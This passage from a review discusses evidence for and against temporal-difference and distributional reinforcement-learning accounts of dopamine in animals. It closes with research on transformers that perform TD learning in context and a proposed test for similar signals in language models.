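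### Learning rates in the monkey cortex

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside the dopamine system. Two macaques chose between pictures that signalled different chances of a fixed reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, 41 of 213 neurons responded to the chance of reward with opposite signs at the choice and the outcome, as a TD error does.

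The differences among these neurons' reversal points were consistent across halves of the trials and across two sets of pictures, so the neurons were not simply responding to particular images. Neurons with higher reversal points at the choice gave more weight to positive errors at the outcome (correlation 0.41). More optimistic neurons tended to lie further forward in the region. Two other prefrontal areas showed no reliable pattern, though they contained few error-like neurons.

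Muller and colleagues used each neuron's average firing as its baseline, so their result may have a simpler explanation. A neuron whose response curve bends upward would seem optimistic at the choice and respond more steeply to positive errors at the outcome, whatever it had learned. Their second dataset is more informative because it concerns the speed of learning.

In that task, four cues changed in value every five to nine trials. If a cue that used to bring nothing starts to bring a reward of 10, a predictor with a positive learning rate of 0.6 has errors of 10, 4 and 1.6 over the next three trials. With a rate of 0.2, the errors are 10, 8 and 6.4. An optimistic neuron's response to good surprises should therefore fade quickly and its response to bad surprises slowly. A pessimistic neuron should show the reverse.

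Muller and colleagues fitted four versions of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to 94 error-like neurons. The versions differed in whether a neuron could learn at different rates from positive and negative errors, and whether its firing could have different slopes for the two. The version that allowed both predicted held-out trials best. The balance between a neuron's two learning rates was stable across halves of the data (a correlation of 0.62). It also correlated, more weakly, with the balance between the neuron's two slopes (about 0.37). These results support the learning rule itself in cortical neurons, but they do not show that the neurons Dabney and colleagues studied learn in the same way.

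### Variance, delay and discount rates

Three papers in *Nature* in 2025 extended the idea. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a striatal circuit in trained mice that tracks how variable a reward is, according to AZoLifeSciences' summary, *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025). The circuit relies on opposition between striatal neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor and those that carry the D2 receptor.

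In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) use simulations to suggest how two such groups could store a spread. They gave the D1 predictor learning rates in the ratio 3:1 and the D2 predictor 1:3, like the optimist and the pessimist in the worked example. In one version, each predictor learned from its own error, and in another, both learned from a single error calculated from the sum of their predictions.

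When both predictions learn from the same error, good surprises mostly raise the D1 prediction and bad ones mostly lower the D2 prediction, so the two drift apart. If learned values also decay a little at each step, the gap settles at a value proportional to the average size of the errors, which is a measure of spread. The striatum could therefore represent variability even if every dopamine neuron sent the same signal, so a variance signal there is consistent with the distributional account of dopamine neurons but doesn't establish it.

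The other two papers concern when a reward will come. In a doctoral thesis, Sousa (2024) pointed out that standard TD learning discards information about the amounts and delays of past rewards, and proposed a version that learns their joint distribution. The published study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), used data from 43 light-identified neurons in six mice. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) describes its starting question as whether different dopamine neurons respond to different combinations of reward features.

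In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) used recordings from mice in two tasks to show that dopamine neurons discount later rewards at different rates. Some neurons mainly reflect immediate rewards and others reflect rewards much further ahead, according to Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology.

A learner with such a mixture of discount factors can tell a large, distant reward from a smaller, nearer one, even if one factor gives them the same value. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 three steps away and a reward of 8.1 one step away both have a value of 7.29. With a factor of 0.5, their values are 1.25 and 4.05. The average of the two discount curves also falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Masset and colleagues suggest that this kind of mixture explains why people and animals often do not discount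 at a constant rate.

### Efficient coding as an alternative

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, offer another explanation for the diversity. They calculated how a fixed number of neurons with a limited number of spikes could convey the most information about the size of a reward. Each neuron in their model has an S-shaped response curve, and the best arrangement places more of these curves where rewards are common. The reversal points therefore cover the range of rewards, as they do in the mouse recordings.

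The link between reversal points and slopes then follows from the shape of the curve. A neuron with a high reversal point responds strongly to few rewards, so it can have a higher maximum rate within the limit on spikes. Its resting rate lies near the bottom of the S, so the curve is shallow below that rate and steep above it. A neuron with a low reversal point has a lower maximum, so the same resting rate lies near the top of its S, with the steep part below and the shallow part above. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation, and explaining it this way doesn't require assuming that the slopes control learning.

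The efficient code also predicts that neurons with higher reversal points have higher maximum firing rates and respond over a wider range of rewards. Schütt and colleagues found both relations in 39 of the neurons that Dabney and colleagues had analysed, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.55. The original distributional theory predicts neither relation. However, the neurons' response curves were shallower than the ideal ones, and Schütt and colleagues had adjusted several parameters to fit the recordings.

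Further support came from monkeys that had learned two cues for rewards of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml. After one cue, all three sizes were equally likely. After the other, the middle size came on 11 trials out of 15. The average reward was the same, but the responses of 31 of 40 neurons rose more steeply with reward size after the second cue. An efficient code should show this change, because its resolution is finest where rewards are most common.

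The two accounts overlap, however. Schütt and colleagues derived a learning rule for the efficient code, and the part that sets each neuron's position on the reward scale closely resembles distributional learning, with bigger steps in one direction than the other. The unequal learning rates in the monkey cortex therefore fit both accounts. The accounts differ over the slopes, which drive the learning in the distributional account but result from the position of the resting rate in the efficient code.

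An experiment could distinguish between them by using light to strengthen the bursts of some dopamine neurons while leaving their dips unchanged. If the slopes drive learning, the reversal points of those neurons should rise over the following trials. Dabney and colleagues proposed a related test in which experimenters stimulate only neurons with a particular level of optimism. This should change the distribution the animal learns, and therefore its choices between safe and risky options.

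A third account, *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, attributes the unequal slopes to normalisation, in which a neuron's response to a reward is divided by a quantity that grows with the reward. Neurons with different constants in this division also have different reversal points and slopes. This would explain the asymmetry, whose cause Dabney and colleagues left open, and is compatible with distributional learning.

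### The same test in a transformer

Researchers could test for this signature among the thousands of units in a language model. Xu and colleagues cite the mouse results in their study of "dopamine neurons", but no one appears to have published such a test on a transformer.

A suitable experiment would have a model play a simple game within its context, with rewards between 0 and 10 points. Researchers would use one set of games to find units that behave like prediction errors, and a separate set to measure each unit's reversal point and slopes. Distributional learning predicts reversal points that differ reliably between units and are higher in units with relatively steep responses to positive errors. It also predicts that if every reward becomes 5, all the reversal points should move to 5, and if the rewards then become either 0 or 10, the reversal points should spread out again in their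 earlier order.

The choice of baseline could easily produce a false positive. A brain cell has a resting rate, but a coordinate of the residual stream has no natural equivalent. Suppose researchers use each unit's average activity instead, and the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A unit whose activity is the square of the reward crosses its average at a reward of about 5.8 and is steeper above that point. A unit whose activity is the square root crosses at about 4.4 and is steeper below. Neither unit's activity depends on a prediction, yet the two would look like optimistic and pessimistic cells with the expected slopes. A safer baseline is the unit's activity after a reward that the prompt had guaranteed, since every prediction error should then be zero. The square unit would fail this check because its activity would vary with the guaranteed reward, from 4 for a reward of 2 to 25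 for a reward of 5.

Decoding a reward distribution would also be weaker evidence in a transformer than in a mouse. Training pushes a language model to give each possible next token a probability that matches how often it occurs. If a prompt lists the results of a game, half of them 0 and half 10, a good model predicts the next result by putting about half of its probability on each. A prediction of 5, the average, would be wrong every time. The model therefore needs information about the whole distribution even if it does no reinforcement learning. One unit might track the chance of a result above 3 and another the chance of a result above 7, and together they would resemble a set of predictors with different levels of optimism.

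The order of the rewards could help distinguish such a tally from distributional learning. A simple tally counts every past result equally, and an ordinary running average weights each result only by how long ago it came. With unequal learning rates, a result's weight also depends on the results that followed it. For an optimistic predictor with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, each good surprise reduces the weight of everything before it by 30%, and each bad surprise reduces it by only 10%. A simple count of tokens would not produce that pattern, especially one in which the differences between units matched their slopes.

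## The case against the temporal-difference account of dopamine

The distributional account revises the temporal-difference (TD) theory of dopamine but keeps the prediction error. Other researchers dispute that dopamine signals this error. They argue that it signals something that, in the classic experiments, merely resembles a prediction error, or that it teaches animals something other than value.

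### Looking back from a reward

The most developed alternative is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). A TD learner predicts what will follow each cue, whereas an ANCCR learner waits until something important happens and then searches its memory for what came before. Rewards are much rarer than cues, so looking back from each reward should take less work than predicting forward from every cue.

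In ANCCR, every event leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially. When a reward arrives, the learner compares each cue's trace at that moment with the trace's average over all times. Suppose a tone sounds once a minute, sugar water follows three seconds later, and traces start at 1 and fade with a time constant of ten seconds. The tone's trace is about 0.74 when the sugar arrives but averages only 0.17, so the tone is a likely cause. The trace of a noise that occurs equally often but at random would average 0.17 both when the sugar arrives and overall.

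This comparison measures how reliably the tone comes before the reward. To decide whether to act on the tone, the animal needs the reverse, how reliably the reward follows the tone, which it can get from Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

If every reward follows a tone but only one tone in ten brings a reward, the result is 100% × 1/10 = 10%. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the animal treats the tone as a cause of reward, and it becomes worth looking back from the tone to find its causes too. In this theory, the dopamine response to an event signals how much the event's causes are worth learning. A trained cue therefore triggers a burst, as in the TD theory.

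Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, report that ANCCR reproduces blocking, over-expectation and other classic results in simulations, so those results cannot distinguish it from the temporal-difference account. They designed eleven tests that could, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice. The table lists the first eight tests.

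| Situation | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get drops of sugar water at random times | Response to sugar starts high, then falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| A drop comes after a longer wait | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Mice learn that sugar follows a tone | Tone response and licking grow together | Tone response grows first | Tone response peaked by the time licking began |
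| Delay grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Tone response shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| The old reward time passes after this change | Dip | No dip | No dip |
| Sugar stops following the tone | Tone response disappears along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| Extra sugar comes between trials | No change, if the learner tracks only the trials | Rapid fall | Fell faster than when sugar stopped |
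| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip | Smaller burst | Smaller burst |

The other three tests concerned the claim that each dopamine response changes the value of the moment just before it. One prediction of this claim is that the response moves gradually back from reward to cue. ANCCR doesn't predict this because it doesn't divide the delay into steps. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all eleven tests.

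The first result is the hardest to explain with the TD theory. A prediction error cannot be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward, yet the dopamine response kept growing as the mice gained experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response did not grow because they were learning that sugar was good.

Whether other results count against TD depends on which TD model one tests. A TD learner that also assigns value to the time between trials would predict a weaker response to the tone when extra sugar arrives during that time. The third result, that the cue response developed before licking began, conflicts with other recordings. In the mice described in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the cue response developed long after licking began.

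### Fewer rewards, faster learning

In a standard TD model, the learning rate is a free parameter, and more pairings of cue and reward within an hour mean more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that more pairings per hour did not produce more learning in mice. One group heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute, for 50 pairings a day. Another got the same pairing every ten minutes, for six a day. The first group took 94 trials on average to learn and the second took 8.8, so both needed about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

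ANCCR predicts this because the learner updates its estimate of how often the cue came before reward only when a reward arrives, but updates its estimates of the cue and reward rates all the time. Bayes' rule works only if these estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each must count ten times as much toward the first estimate.

The rule held for intervals from 30 to 600 seconds but weakened at one hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Neither fewer trials per day nor more time in the apparatus explained the effect. The interval between rewards also mattered more than the interval between tones. When only half of the once-a-minute tones were followed by sugar, mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every tone was followed by sugar.

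Burke and colleagues could not fit these results with a standard TD model. A version whose learning rate grew with the interval between rewards fit almost as well as ANCCR, though it still needed more total time to learn when rewards were far apart. They call this fix ad hoc because a TD model updates at every moment, and nothing in TD learning explains why its updates should scale with the interval between rewards.

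*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers another alternative, in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when a reward will come. Burke and colleagues argue that the results from the half-rewarded group contradict existing theories of this kind. Skipping half of the rewards doubles both the tone time and the waiting time per reward, so these theories predict no change in the number of rewards needed for learning.

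The same group also tested the sign of the signal. In a TD model, a cue's value produces both the burst at the cue and the dip when the reward is omitted, so the two should develop together. If value spreads back gradually from the reward, the dip should even come first. In six mice, the burst appeared after about 25 omission trials and the dip only after about 107. The burst had reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its final size.

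The limit on how far dopamine activity can fall doesn't explain the delay, because it would cut off the largest dips and make the dips seem to level off sooner. Burke and colleagues accept that a TD model might fit if the animal first learned that the tone predicts sugar and only later learned when it would arrive. But such a model would not produce the gradual backward movement that Amo and colleagues reported.

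### Extra rewards, announced and unannounced

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested ANCCR where its prediction differs from that of some TD models. Mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. One group then got extra water on trials with no odour. A second group got the same extra water, but only after a new odour, C.

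In both groups, half of all rewards now came without odour A before them. If mice learn by looking back from rewards, odour A should lose the same amount of influence in both groups. But licking after odour A fell only in the group whose extra water came without a cue. The dopamine response to odour A also fell strongly in that group and much less in the other.

A TD model can explain this through the value of waiting. The error at odour A is the odour's discounted value minus the value of waiting just before it. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting. If that value rises from 0 to 0.3 and odour A's discounted value is 0.75, the error drops from 0.75 to 0.45. When odour C announces the extra water, the model can assign much of the water's value to that odour instead of to waiting.

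The explanation works only with the right set of states. A TD model with no states between trials predicts no drop in either group, and one that perfectly times the whole interval predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues found that recurrent neural networks trained with a TD method developed states similar to those of their best hand-built model, so the successful states need not be arbitrary.

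ANCCR's supporters answered in Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They suggest that the mice partly treated the two odours as the same cue. If so, every reward in the second group would still have followed a familiar kind of odour, which would have protected the response to A. They point out that Qian's mice learned about the second odour unusually fast, as this idea predicts. However, they added the idea to ANCCR after the result, and they acknowledge that neither theory accounts for such generalisation by itself.

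Their new experiments are stronger evidence. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking. A second group also heard A without sugar but kept getting sugar after B. After a further phase with no sugar at all, both tones brought sugar again. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned.

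ANCCR's explanation of the difference is that the animal stops licking because the rate of rewards falls to zero, but it still remembers that A used to come before sugar. In this account, only sugar without A before it can erase that memory. The memory also survived when the researchers silenced the mice's dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B.

Some TD models also allow memories to survive, by assuming that the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop. One such model fitted the results from the first two groups. To distinguish it from ANCCR, Jeong and colleagues had a third group hear A without sugar for five days and only then get sugar with B. Mice that had inferred a new context during those five days should have kept their memory of A, but this group relearned A slowly. The type of network that Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce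 the difference between the first two groups. These results challenge specific TD models more than the error signal itself, because either account needs added assumptions to explain how animals store memories.

The new study also reinterprets dips in dopamine. Burwell and colleagues had found that animals stopped responding sooner when researchers removed the dip after an omitted reward. If the dip were a negative prediction error, removing it should have slowed that change. In ANCCR, the dip keeps the animal from linking the cue to the reward's omission. The evidence on dips is mixed, because Chang and colleagues got rats to respond less to cues by silencing dopamine neurons when food arrived. ANCCR can explain their result too, as a fall in the estimated size of the reward.

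### The missing clock

When a reward comes several seconds after a cue and nothing happens in between, a TD learner must represent the passing time internally. Most models do this by giving each cue a chain of states, one for each moment after it. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) argues that this is implausible. An animal doesn't know in advance which cues will matter or how long the delay will be, so its brain would need a long, reliable chain for every cue it might encounter.

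A general-purpose network that responds to all cues would not solve the problem. In simulations by Cone and colleagues, such a network's activity followed a different path after cue C depending on whether A had come before B or B before A. The network could learn to ignore the other cues, but only if something had already identified C as the important one. Recordings from the striatum and hippocampus show cells that fire in sequence between a cue and a reward, but these sequences generally appear after learning and stretch or rearrange when the delay changes.

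Cone and colleagues also tested a prediction common to many TD models, that the total error in a trial doesn't rise during learning. In the earlier worked example, the errors at the cue and at the reward always added up to the reward received. With discounting, the total can only shrink. They re-analysed several sets of recordings, including the one in which Amo and colleagues found the backward shift, and found that the total response sometimes rose temporarily during learning.

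In their alternative, FLEX, the brain builds its clock as it learns. The dopamine response to the cue grows first. The brain can inhibit the response to the reward only after it has learned the delay, so for a while both responses are large. This late inhibition also produces the dip when an expected reward doesn't come, which fits the order that Burke and colleagues observed. After training, the signal in FLEX looks much like a TD error. The two theories differ mainly during learning, but most of the classic monkey recordings came from well-trained animals.

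### Ramps

Since 2013, researchers have reported that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A well-trained TD learner should have no error during the approach. If a place is worth 0.81 and the next is worth 0.9, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value, which rises as the animal nears the reward.

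Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this by suddenly moving mice forward in a virtual corridor. A value signal should rise to a higher level and continue from there, whereas a TD error should spike briefly because the value changes a lot in one step. Dopamine spiked, and the spike was larger for longer jumps and for jumps that ended nearer the reward. Dopamine also ramped up more steeply when the corridor moved past faster. Both results support the view that dopamine tracks change in value.

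A TD error can form a ramp if the learned values rise too steeply. With values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 at three successive places and a discount factor of 0.9, the errors are 0.13 and 0.2. Learning should correct these values, though, so something must keep them wrong. Uncertainty about location could do this, and so could gradual forgetting, because the animal would have to relearn the forgotten value on each run.

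A third possibility is that the brain has two sets of values. One set is stored and changes slowly, while the other is inferred quickly from a map of the surroundings. Inferred values could then train the stored ones:

δ = r + γV(next place, inferred and stored values combined) − V(previous place, stored value only)

Early in training the stored values are near zero, so the error mostly follows the inferred value of the next place. That value rises towards the goal, and the error ramps up with it. The ramp fades as the stored values catch up. Guru and colleagues (2020) saw ramps shrink with long training and return when the rewards changed places. Krausz and colleagues (2023) found that a single outcome changed the next ramp even when the animal took another route to the same goal, which suggests the animal was using a map.

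Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that ramps depend on the wait between trials, which none of these explanations had singled out. Mice heard an eight-second tone, and sugar water followed one second later. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed steadily in pitch, which showed the mice how close the reward was. The wait between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Ramps appeared only with the changing tone and the short wait. In another task, where mice ran down a virtual corridor, ramps also appeared only when the wait was short.

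ANCCR predicts this if memory traces fade faster when events come more often, because the cues nearest the reward then get most of the credit. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to decide between theories. Other accounts could fit the result if the discount factor changed with the wait between trials. But the value account would need stronger discounting at short waits, while one TD account would need weaker discounting, and neither explains why the factor should change.

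The result is also hard to explain with two sets of values. In the tone experiment, ramps appeared on the first day of short waits, but the mice already knew the tone and the reward, so their stored values should have caught up by then. ANCCR does not easily explain the other finding, that ramps can fade with training. Floeder and colleagues suggest that memory traces may last longer as an environment becomes familiar, but they call this speculative.

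### Associations without value

The TD update adds value to whatever came before the error. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues asked whether dopamine does this or instead helps an animal learn which event follows which.

In the first experiment, rats learned that a light came before a sound, X, with no food involved. The light then appeared with a second sound, C, again before X. Blocking would normally keep rats from learning much about C. The experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons for one second as X began, and later paired X with food.

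When the rats next heard C alone, they spent more time at the food port than when they heard a control sound. They had evidently linked C to X, and X to food. But they did not press a lever more often to hear C than to hear the control sound, although they did press to hear X. Psychologists use this lever test to measure a cue's own value, because rats normally keep pressing even when the food that the cue predicts has lost its appeal.

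The second experiment tested a case where the two explanations predict opposite results. After a dozen pairings of two neutral sounds, followed by training in which the second sound brings food, rats also approach the food port when they hear the first. After 48 pairings this effect weakens, apparently because the rats learn to treat the second sound differently when it follows the first. Stimulation should therefore make rats approach more if it adds value, but less if it speeds up learning of the sequence, because a dozen pairings would then have the effect of many more. The stimulated rats did not show the usual preference for the first sound over a control sound.

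In the third experiment, one sound was normally followed by food and another was not, but a light before the sound reversed this. Stimulation helped rats learn this rule faster. After 280 pairings of the light with stimulation, they still pressed no more for the light than control rats did.

Finding no difference in groups of six to fourteen rats is weak evidence that a cue has no value. The reduced response in the second experiment is stronger evidence, because added value should have increased the response. The same rats did press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and other researchers have given cues value by pairing them with stimulation many times. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that dopamine's effects depend on its timing and on the events around it.

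Seitz and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers have studied dopamine errors almost entirely with cues that come before rewards. But Kendig and Bradfield (2022) describe experiments in which rats also needed dopamine to learn about a neutral cue that came after the reward. The standard TD update has no obvious way to explain this, because it assigns credit only to earlier events.

Behaviour can also be a poor measure of learning. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) combined data analysis with modelling and found that dopamine affects an animal's response to a cue directly, as well as through learning. An animal might therefore respond more during dopamine stimulation without having learned anything. Sharpe and colleagues checked for this in their third experiment by turning off the laser on half the trials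 of a final session, and the rats responded the same way whether the laser was on or off.

### Learning rates, actions and features

Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues (2023) followed mice learning a task from the start. They proposed that the animals adjust their behaviour directly, without first learning values, and that dopamine sets the learning rate. In the TD update, V ← V + αδ, dopamine would then correspond to α instead of δ. In an interview with The Transmitter, Coddington pointed out that dopamine responses to expected rewards usually shrink with training but do not disappear. A learning rate should shrink this way, because large adjustments late in learning would overshoot.

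A learning rate and a prediction error are easy to confuse from recordings alone, because the size of an update depends on their product. Burke and colleagues count ANCCR among the theories in which dopamine controls how much an animal learns. Dips in dopamine are harder to explain as a simple learning rate, because lowering the rate slows learning, whereas a negative error changes its direction.

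Dopamine also serves different purposes in different parts of the brain. Some dopamine neurons that send axons to the tail of the striatum respond to threats rather than rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found signals in this region that they call action prediction errors, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. These errors could strengthen a habit through repetition, even if the action brought no reward. In songbirds, dopamine signals errors in the bird's own song. When a female answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons responded to her call and stopped responding to water.

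Dopamine responses also vary within the ventral tegmental area, the source of many of the classic recordings. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues reported in 2019 that dopamine neurons there responded to sights, movements and other features of a virtual maze. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard model to explain the data easily.

Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that each dopamine neuron receives information about only a few features. If the total value is a sum of parts, each neuron can calculate the change in its own part, and the neurons' signals add up to the standard TD error. Single neurons would then respond to features even though the population signalled an error. Dudman objects that the model matches the general pattern of the recorded responses but not their exact sizes.

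### Whether any result could refute the theory

Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed ANCCR, thinks the TD theory has become too flexible because someone can find inputs that make a TD model fit almost any data. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation, replied that ruling out one TD model does not rule out the whole class. He told The Transmitter that his group had repeated the tests by Jeong and colleagues and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, but that it had not yet published this work.

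Namboodiri accepts the distinction but says that no single TD model captures all the known results. An animal presumably does not switch algorithms between experiments. The studies in this section partly support his concern, because their TD explanations rely on different states, discount factors and learning rates. But ANCCR also has adjustable parts, including its threshold, the lifetime of its memory traces and now generalisation between cues.

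A fairer test would fix a model's states and settings using one experiment, then use the model to predict the results of another. Qian and colleagues removed some of the modeller's freedom by letting a network learn its own states. The same framework failed when Jeong and colleagues applied it to their memory experiment. Testing ANCCR with its settings fixed across all of these experiments would be equally useful.

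### Common ground and stricter criteria

Few researchers on either side dispute the original recordings. Erin Calipari, who doubts the standard theory, says that better tools have changed how researchers interpret the data, but not the data themselves. Both sides also agree that brief changes in dopamine affect learning, that past experience shapes the response to a reward, and that dopamine neurons do not all send the same signal. Defenders such as Daw want to extend the 1997 theory rather than preserve it unchanged.

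The dispute makes five of the earlier criteria for a TD error stricter:

- **Timing:** Researchers need to follow the signal throughout learning. A comparison of the first and last trials cannot separate a TD error from FLEX or ANCCR.
- **Sign:** The dip at a missing reward should develop along with the burst at the cue, unless the model explains why the animal learns the timing later.
- **Size:** Researchers should choose the states and the discount factor before they compare the model with the signal.
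- **Distinctness:** The alternatives now include causal relevance, a learning rate and an action error, as well as reward, value and surprise.
- **Causal role:** Adding or removing the signal should change learning in a later test without the manipulation. The test should also show whether the animal learned a value or a link between events, since ANCCR and the learning-rate account also predict that dopamine affects learning.

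## The case that language models compute temporal-difference errors in context

Two lines of research support this claim. Theorists have built small transformers that provably run temporal-difference (TD) learning on the contents of a prompt, and have found that training can produce the same weights. Interpretability researchers have found signals that resemble TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model that learned only by predicting text, and have found that removing them makes the model perform worse.

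### A transformer that runs TD learning

A transformer with fixed weights would have to do its TD updates between its first layer and its last. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is possible. Their transformer reads a series of transitions, each consisting of a state, a reward and the next state, and estimates the value of one further state, the query, but does not choose actions.

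A list of numbers, φ, describes each state, and the estimated value of a state is a weighted sum of those numbers, w·φ. In the simplest case, φ has one position per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, so w is just a list of the states' values. The prompt is a matrix with one column for each of the n transitions and a last column for the query:

| | Transition 1 | Transition 2 | … | Transition n | Query |
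|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | φ₀ | φ₁ | … | φₙ₋₁ | φ(query) |
| Next state, discounted | γφ₁ | γφ₂ | … | γφₙ | 0 |
| Reward | R₁ | R₂ | … | Rₙ | 0 |

Each column is the starting vector of one token. An ordinary attention layer scores the other tokens and then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues left softmax out, a common simplification called linear attention. One layer then does the following to the matrix Z:

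Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

ZᵀQZ scores every pair of columns, M keeps the query from serving as evidence, and P determines what one column passes to another. In the construction, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom-right corner, so the layers pass on only the bottom row and change only the bottom row. Q is zero except for its top rows, which hold −I and I side by side, where I is the identity matrix. If φₖ and φₖ₊₁ are the two states in one column, and φᵢ is the starting state of another transition, the score between them is

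−φᵢ · (φₖ − γφₖ₊₁)

The score is positive if the other transition started where this one ended, and negative if both started in the same place.

These weights turn the bottom row into a row of TD errors. The bottom number in a transition's column starts out as the reward. After any number of layers, it equals

R + γ w·φ(next state) − w·φ(state)

where w has the value it has reached at that depth. Each layer changes w by the average, over all n transitions, of the TD error times φ(state). The network never stores w itself, but the query's bottom number equals −w·φ(query), and the model outputs this number with its sign reversed.

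Each layer therefore performs one round of TD learning over the whole context. Suppose the prompt contains a single trial, in which a cue leads to a midpoint and the midpoint leads to a reward of 1. If γ is 1, each layer corrects each value by half its error, because the update averages over the two transitions.

| | Error from cue to midpoint | Error from midpoint to reward | Value of cue | Value of midpoint |
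|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After layer 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first three rows contain the same errors as trials 1 to 3 of the earlier worked example with a halfway state. That learner needed a new trial for each round of errors, whereas the transformer processes one trial repeatedly. The error still moves back from the reward towards the cue, but across layers instead of trials.

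All the values start at zero, so the errors in the first layer equal the rewards. Transformers use the value of the next state only from the second layer on, so a one-layer transformer never uses it.

Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer version on 300 randomly generated tasks with different states, rewards and policies. With the weights fixed, its estimates became more accurate as the prompt got longer. They also found weights that run other learning rules, including TD(λ), which spreads each error over earlier states with less weight on those further back, and the residual gradient method, which adjusts the next state's value along with the previous one. Since a transformer can run several rules, it matters more which one it learns in training.

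### What training produces

Wang and colleagues generated thousands of small tasks from Boyan's chain, a standard test for reinforcement learning algorithms, with random transition probabilities, rewards and state descriptions. They trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, to give good value estimates. Every entry of P and Q was free to change, and nothing in the training required the layers to run TD learning. After 4,000 tasks, P and Q, averaged over 30 training runs, closely matched the constructed ones, apart from their scale.

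Training also produced these weights in models with two and four layers. With one layer, it produced a simpler version that leaves out the next-state part of Q, which a single layer doesn't need. TD learning did not appear when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same state descriptions, presumably because the model could then store part of the answer in its weights. The overall result also held for transformers with softmax and for tasks based on CartPole, in which a learner balances a pole on a cart.

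The training program used TD errors to adjust the weights, so the network might have learned a TD method only because it was trained with one. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, checked this by training some networks with Monte Carlo targets, which are the discounted sums of the rewards that followed each state and are calculated without a TD error. They trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 tasks, with 20 runs for each method. Both methods produced the TD weights, and the remaining noise in the weights also looked alike. This result matters for language models because next-token training doesn't use a TD error either.

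The follow-up also helps explain why training leads to these weights. It proves that the average update in both TD and Monte Carlo training would move the TD weights by an amount that approaches zero as the number of layers grows without limit. Because this amount cannot be negative, the TD weights are a global minimum of it in that limit. The proof works because each extra layer reduces the error in the network's estimate. With L layers, the remaining error is at most γ^L times the largest value, or about 4% of that value when γ is 0.9 and L is 30.

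But there may be other global minima, and the proof doesn't show that training must reach this one. It also assumes that all layers share their weights and that the prompt lists every state exactly once, together with the average of the states that can follow it. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues proved a weaker result for a single layer. They showed that once the weights enter a certain family, the average training update keeps them in it, but they left open whether training gets them there.

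*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to the softmax attention that real transformers use. Its layer has two parallel attention heads. One updates the estimated value of each state, and the other updates the discounted value of the next state. For each state, the layer adds a weighted average of all the TD errors in the context, with the most weight on transitions that started from similar states.

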